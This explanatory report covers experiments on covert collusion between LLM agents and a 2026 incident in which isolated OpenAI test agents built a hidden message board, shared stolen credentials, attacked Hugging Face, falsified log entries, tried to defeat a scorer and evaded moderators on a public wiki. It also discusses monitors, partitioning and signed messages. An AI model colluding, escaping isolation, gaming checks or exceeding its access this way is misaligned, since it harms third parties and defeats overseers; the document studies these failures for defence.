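Sellers can coordinate by watching public prices, but agents inside a company often need information that only their partners have. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared control runs, in which every agent used one public channel, with runs in which two agents on a team could also message each other privately. Those two agents' instructions still told them only to help the team.

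The researchers measured regret, which is how much more an agent could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. They subtracted the pair's average regret from that of the other agents. If the pair missed out on one point each and the others missed out on three each, the pair had an advantage of two. A language model also read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

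| Effect of adding a private channel | Normal instructions | Instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage increased | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The number of models that moved up is weak evidence of an effect under normal instructions, because any increase counted, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to move up or down, at least 11 of 19 would move up about 32% of the time. At least 15 would do so only about 1% of the time, so the evidence is much stronger for pairs already instructed to favour themselves.

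Some of the private messages were also hard to distinguish from ordinary teamwork. In one, an agent with normal instructions suggested that the pair take different tasks to avoid duplicating work. A pair instructed to favour itself planned to nudge the others into doing the heavy work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the private channel gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, so secrecy may not explain the whole effect. Most of the teams ran on a single model, so mixed teams might behave differently.

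In a simulated hospital, colluders also achieved their aims more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared resources. Agents from individual departments sometimes failed because they had too few useful actions available. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims each reduced collusion significantly.

A private channel helps agents collude only if they choose to use it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in competitive games either a private channel or secret strategic hints shared with a partner. They told the agents that the tool was unfair to the other players. Ten of 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused.

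Those refusals depended on the wording. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will refuse a private channel that looks like an ordinary tool just because it refuses an openly dishonest offer.

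The tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed, so a single refusal could prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases, and only 3% of its proposed alliances formed. This gives some support to Drexler's view that variety makes collusion harder. A group of copies that all accept would have no refuser to prevent an alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models play Liar's Bar, a card game in which players lie about the cards they put down and only the next player may challenge them. With the private channel, colluders challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Almost 80% of their private messages revealed the sender's cards, and about 74% contained an agreement not to challenge each other.

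The hints also included an instruction for partners not to challenge each other, but gave them no way to exchange messages during the game. Comparing the two tools helps separate what agents can achieve with a shared plan from what they gain by talking. The researchers measured how equally rewards were distributed among the players, with 1 meaning everyone earned the same.

| Game | No secret tool | Shared hints | Private channel |
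|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| Cleanup, a game about sharing resources | 0.937 | 0.786 | 0.670 |

In Liar's Bar, the shared plan increased inequality about a third as much as the channel did. The comparison is less reliable for Cleanup, because the players received the channel five games earlier than the hints. The partners with hints had also had some contact, since they first formed an alliance through an invitation. Even so, the results suggest that a shared plan can sustain some collusion after communication stops, while a live channel adds much more.

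### Which kinds of collusion partitioning reduces

Partitioning information should work best against schemes that depend on facts the colluders do not already share. A card player is less able to protect a partner's bluff without knowing the partner's hand, and an agent that wants a colleague to approve a particular false invoice has to identify it somehow. Coordination that comes from shared training, or from information all the agents can see, is much harder to prevent this way.

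| How the agents coordinate | Likely effect of partitioning |
|---|---|
| Exchange private facts or negotiate a plan | Large reduction, if it covers files and tools as well as messages |
| Recruit partners and divide up jobs | Reduction, especially if it also hides names and roles |
| Watch each other's prices or results and retaliate | Little reduction unless it also hides or delays the results |
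| Choose the same focal point | Little reduction, though different labels and orderings may help |
| Expect a copy to reason alike | Some reduction if it hides who the other agents are |
| Follow a harmful preference learned in training | None |

The evidence is strongest for private facts and plans, where experiments have compared agents with and without a communication channel. The effects of hiding identities and shuffling labels are inferred from how the models responded to those cues, and nobody appears to have tested either measure as a defence against collusion. All of these benefits also depend on the agents staying isolated, and in July 2026 supposedly isolated agents found each other through a message board.

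Hiding results also has a drawback for the operator, because an agent that cannot see how other agents behave cannot report their misconduct. The operator could instead send the results to a separate auditor, preferably one that runs on a different model and is not told which model produced the work.

An operator can also measure how much coordination remains without communication. It can run each agent separately on the same task, with no shared files or messages, and check whether their choices still fit together in ways that harm the operator. If they do, tighter compartments won't solve the problem, and the operator will have to change the model, the incentives or the information that every agent receives.

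## What happened when isolated agents found each other in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to send each other messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is relevant to both uses of compartments because OpenAI set up the partition and the agents built their own network inside it.

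*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and let the company remove confidential details before publication. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

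### How the agents noticed each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specific weakness. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model the company did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They could all install software packages from Artifactory, a store OpenAI ran on its own network.

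Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Stuck agents began exploring the store for a way to cheat and saw traces of packages that other agents had fetched, so they knew that others were working in parallel before any agent had sent a message.

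One agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, noticed that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could read the folders' names. Late on 8 July it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents found it and replied by creating folders with their answers as the names.

| Time | Agents taking part | Messages, not counting files |
|---|---|---|
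| 3 hours after the first message | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 | 1,953 |
| End of 13 July | About 1,200 | About 63,000 |

By then the agents had also shared more than 5,000 files. OpenAI contributed to the growth by launching more agents on 10 and 11 July. Even so, the participants were at most about 6% of the agents in the test.

A few inventive agents are enough to defeat a partition if the others can find what they build. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a channel. The chance that at least one of them does so is

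1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

An operator who tests the partition on a few hundred agents could easily find no channel, because the same formula gives only a 3% chance of one among 300 agents.

### A new board within three days

The July board followed an earlier one. On 12 May an agent left a note in the store asking others for a missing file, and more agents then began using the store to exchange information. Their activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the store to deal with the security problems they had found, incidentally erasing the messages.

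The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI records the first new message between agents at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, less than 63 hours after the store came online. Wijk and colleagues date the main board to about 23:00 that day, some five hours after agents had started a smaller one. PHASEONE10841 did not know about the smaller board, so agents had the idea of a board at least twice.

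The new agents could not read the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board. The company thinks the habit of contacting other agents came from training that gave models an approved tool for working together, and that later training reinforced it. Rebuilding the store removed text that agents might have read, but it did not change the model's weights.

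Some evidence supports this explanation. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Opportunity may also have mattered, since any capable agent with an impossible task and access to a shared service might try the same thing. Comparing models trained with and without the approved tool would help separate the two causes.

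The agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes twice. One agent set up a mailbox on 9 July that nobody used, and another had the same idea about five hours later, apparently without having seen the first. Some of what looks like coordination on the board may therefore be similar agents solving the same problem in the same way without communicating.

### What one agent gave away

The agents built an open board rather than dividing into cells, as a careful covert group would have. Any agent that found the board could read the messages and see the names under which others had posted. This arrangement most resembled the network of nine in which everyone knows everyone, where a single capture exposes the whole group.

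The agents had something like a chain of command. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841, received that agent's notes and started assigning work. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to run risky experiments. These recruiters worked in the open, so they hid nobody, unlike spy-ring recruiters who act as cut-outs.

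Investigators could therefore use the board to find its members. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later searched for the board's name followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages, and found 1,196 transcripts.

| Transcripts | Number | Share of the agents' activity |
|---|---|---|
| First set, from signs of the break-in | About 285 | About 30% |
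| First set plus those that mentioned the board | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% |

The comparison is imperfect because the first search also used the board's location as a term, and the two percentages come from slightly different samples. It still shows how much one shared name can reveal. Every participant had to use the board's name to read or post, so it appeared in almost all of their transcripts.

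Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents search the transcripts for the writers of 100 random messages. The agents found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages, and a likely writer for another six. If the transcripts had been missing the writers of 5% of all messages, a sample of 100 would have had at most one untraced message only about 4% of the time. The investigators' estimate that their transcripts covered the writers of well over 95% of messages therefore looks sound, provided the six likely matches are correct.

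This tracing required both the board, which contained the messages and the names their writers had chosen, and OpenAI's transcripts, which showed which agent had written what. An intruder who captured one agent could have read the board but, without the transcripts, would not have known which run was using each name. Wijk and colleagues were unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent until they received the fuller set of transcripts.

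Many agents built their names from task numbers, so an investigator with the list of tasks could have used such names to narrow the search. Two agents that called themselves 23619E and 23619B, for example, were working on the same task.

No agent volunteered any of this to a person, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that had considered it. Some of them thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Reading the agents' written reasoning would have been far more useful than waiting for them to report, because they often expressed great excitement in it when they discovered the board.

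### What the records missed

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also communicated through other parts of the store, files on an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face, so the board was an incomplete record of what they told each other. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the store. The investigators thought this was about right but did not check it carefully, and their searches suggested that channels outside the store carried only a small minority of the messages.

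The transcripts were also incomplete. Sandboxes sometimes reset themselves and erased recent activity. The investigators estimate that these resets removed 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts stopped early, and about 7% of transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries that the investigators noticed were all small, obvious tests, but a successful attempt would have been harder to notice. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

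A bigger weakness is that AI agents did most of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, with about $400,000 in free credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. In one case they overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and in another they invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

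GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

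This resembles the finding by Goel and colleagues that models give higher marks to models like themselves. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have caught it if it had lied. A model from a different company might have been a better analyst, or at least a useful check.

The figures depend on AI judgement to different degrees. The 1,196 transcripts came from a simple text search. The count of about 63,000 messages came from fixed rules that AI agents helped to write. The figure of 700 attackers and most of the statements about motives are the least certain, because they come from GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

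### Shared background and a shared mistake

The agents seemed to understand messages that would have baffled an outsider. PHASEONE10841's first request contained little more than a task label, the words "no consumer" and an appeal for ideas. "No consumer" meant that nothing else in the program used the faulty code's output, so the fault could not reveal the answer. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents respond to such messages at once.

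One tentative explanation, given in a footnote, is that the agents may have had enough in common to fill in what the abbreviated messages left out, since they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. They could also have learned the abbreviations from earlier messages, and nobody has reported giving the same messages to an unrelated model for comparison. Agents on GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, so identical weights were not essential.

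If the explanation is right, a monitor that runs on a different model from the agents using the channel is less likely to sympathise with them, but it may also understand less of what they write. The investigators' AI analysts needed a lot of surrounding context to interpret messages, even though they ran on a model that had taken part. To provide context, an operator could give the monitor each agent's task and recent actions along with its messages.

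The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They got this idea from the paper that introduced ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating. Although the agents had worked out the answers to their tasks early on, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the supposed check, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

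A common cause and contagion probably both contributed to the shared mistake. Agents that read the same paper could make it separately, and newcomers picked it up from the board. For example, PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict. Experiments on the board could have corrected the mistake, but agents avoided the simplest one, submitting the answer to see what happened, partly because submitting usually ended an agent's run before it could learn the result.

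### Impersonation and signed messages

Anyone posting on the board could use any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unintended action. A second agent worried in its reasoning that someone might do the same on purpose.

The agents responded with digital signatures. An agent created a pair of keys, published one, and signed its messages with the other, which it kept secret. Others could use the published key to check that the same agent had written all the messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents checked signatures before acting, but one seemed to trust a signature without checking it.

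A signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first published the key, not that the agent's original claim about its identity was true. An investigator who captured an agent and found its secret key could also have sent convincing orders in its name. Before 13 July, anyone with access to the board could have posted false orders without capturing an agent.

Signing made the group harder to infiltrate, but it also made the group easier to map because it tied each series of messages to one writer. A group that wanted to hide its structure would have tried to break those ties. The agents seem to have been more concerned about mix-ups among themselves than about people reading the board. Their transcripts contain many plans to get past automatic checks, but only rare, weak signs of hiding from humans.

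### The German wiki

Agents had already used a public website in the same way in May and June 2026, when they posted on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names over six weeks. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits and says that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Both articles draw on work by independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective.

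| | Package store | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,200 agents | 3,700 names; the number of agents is unknown |
| Posts | Over 70,000 messages and files | About 18,000 messages |
| Who could read them | Agents and staff with access to the store | Anyone |
| What followed deletion | New agents started another board | Agents made backup pages |

According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a human moderator first cleaned up the agents' posts on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies whose names started with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

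The messages in the package store also began with "zz", but this is poor evidence of a link between the two groups. Wijk and colleagues think the agents there chose "zz" because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages first.

Outsiders could investigate the wiki without OpenAI's help because its pages were public. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteer researchers later found more sites where agents had gathered. But without transcripts, outsiders could not count the agents or see why they had posted.

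OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and said nothing publicly. The company acknowledged that its agents had written to several internet sites in a reply quoted in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It said it had considered this similar to misbehaviour already described in its research publications, and accepted that it needed to disclose more.

Wijk and colleagues say that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and they cite a report by the UK AI Security Institute on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing.

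### Tighter isolation or channels that people can read

The July attack is strong evidence that separating agents matters. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. If the agents had been unable to communicate, only that agent could have used them. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

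Most of the agents needed little persuading to join. In an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. But messages could overcome an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

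Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 472* (2026) that he expects more capable agents to create their own communication systems more often. He worries that this will make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals.

However, agents are hard to isolate. They need software packages, and any service that accepts input from one agent and shows something to another can carry messages. Closing the main board might have moved the conversation to a smaller channel, where investigators would have found it harder to detect. OpenAI is now adding several independent layers of separation, so that a flaw in one service should not be enough to connect the agents.

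A channel that people can read also has advantages. The board preserved most of the evidence, and agents sometimes used it to restrain each other. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the idea because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had itself supplied the Hugging Face credentials, so it was willing to take part in some misconduct but not all. A few other agents refused to take part in the attack at all.

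Agents can also misbehave when they communicate through approved channels. Clark also covers a swarm of agents that Google DeepMind built to solve mathematical problems together. The agents began cheating and counter-cheating.

A readable channel helps only if someone reads it and acts in time. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the earlier board. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using the store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The July board then ran for almost 11 days before an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to the agents. By then the company had, in effect, caught individual agents twice, and each could have led it to the rest.

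OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company made the judgement knowing what to look for. Under its new rules, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. Agents posting at the average rate of the board's first three hours would send about 400 messages in that hour, so an automatic pause would be safer.

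The choice between isolation and open channels depends on whether the agents need to communicate. In ExploitGym each agent had its own task, so stricter isolation would have interfered little with the test. OpenAI could have given each sandbox a separate read-only copy of the packages and raised an alarm at any trace of another agent. Agents that have to work together need a channel, and the operator should keep a log of it that the agents cannot edit.

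An approved channel might also make agents less likely to build a secret one, but the July incident is not evidence of this because the agents had no approved channel. OpenAI's explanation suggests the opposite risk, since training with such a tool may have taught the model to look for partners when the tool was missing. An operator could test this by giving only some agents a logged channel, then comparing how many in each group improvise their own.

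Impossible tasks need a different remedy. Most of the discussion on the board was about tasks no model had solved, and agents that thought about reporting a problem had no obvious way to do it. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for clarification. An agent that can tell a person it is stuck has less reason to ask another agent for help.
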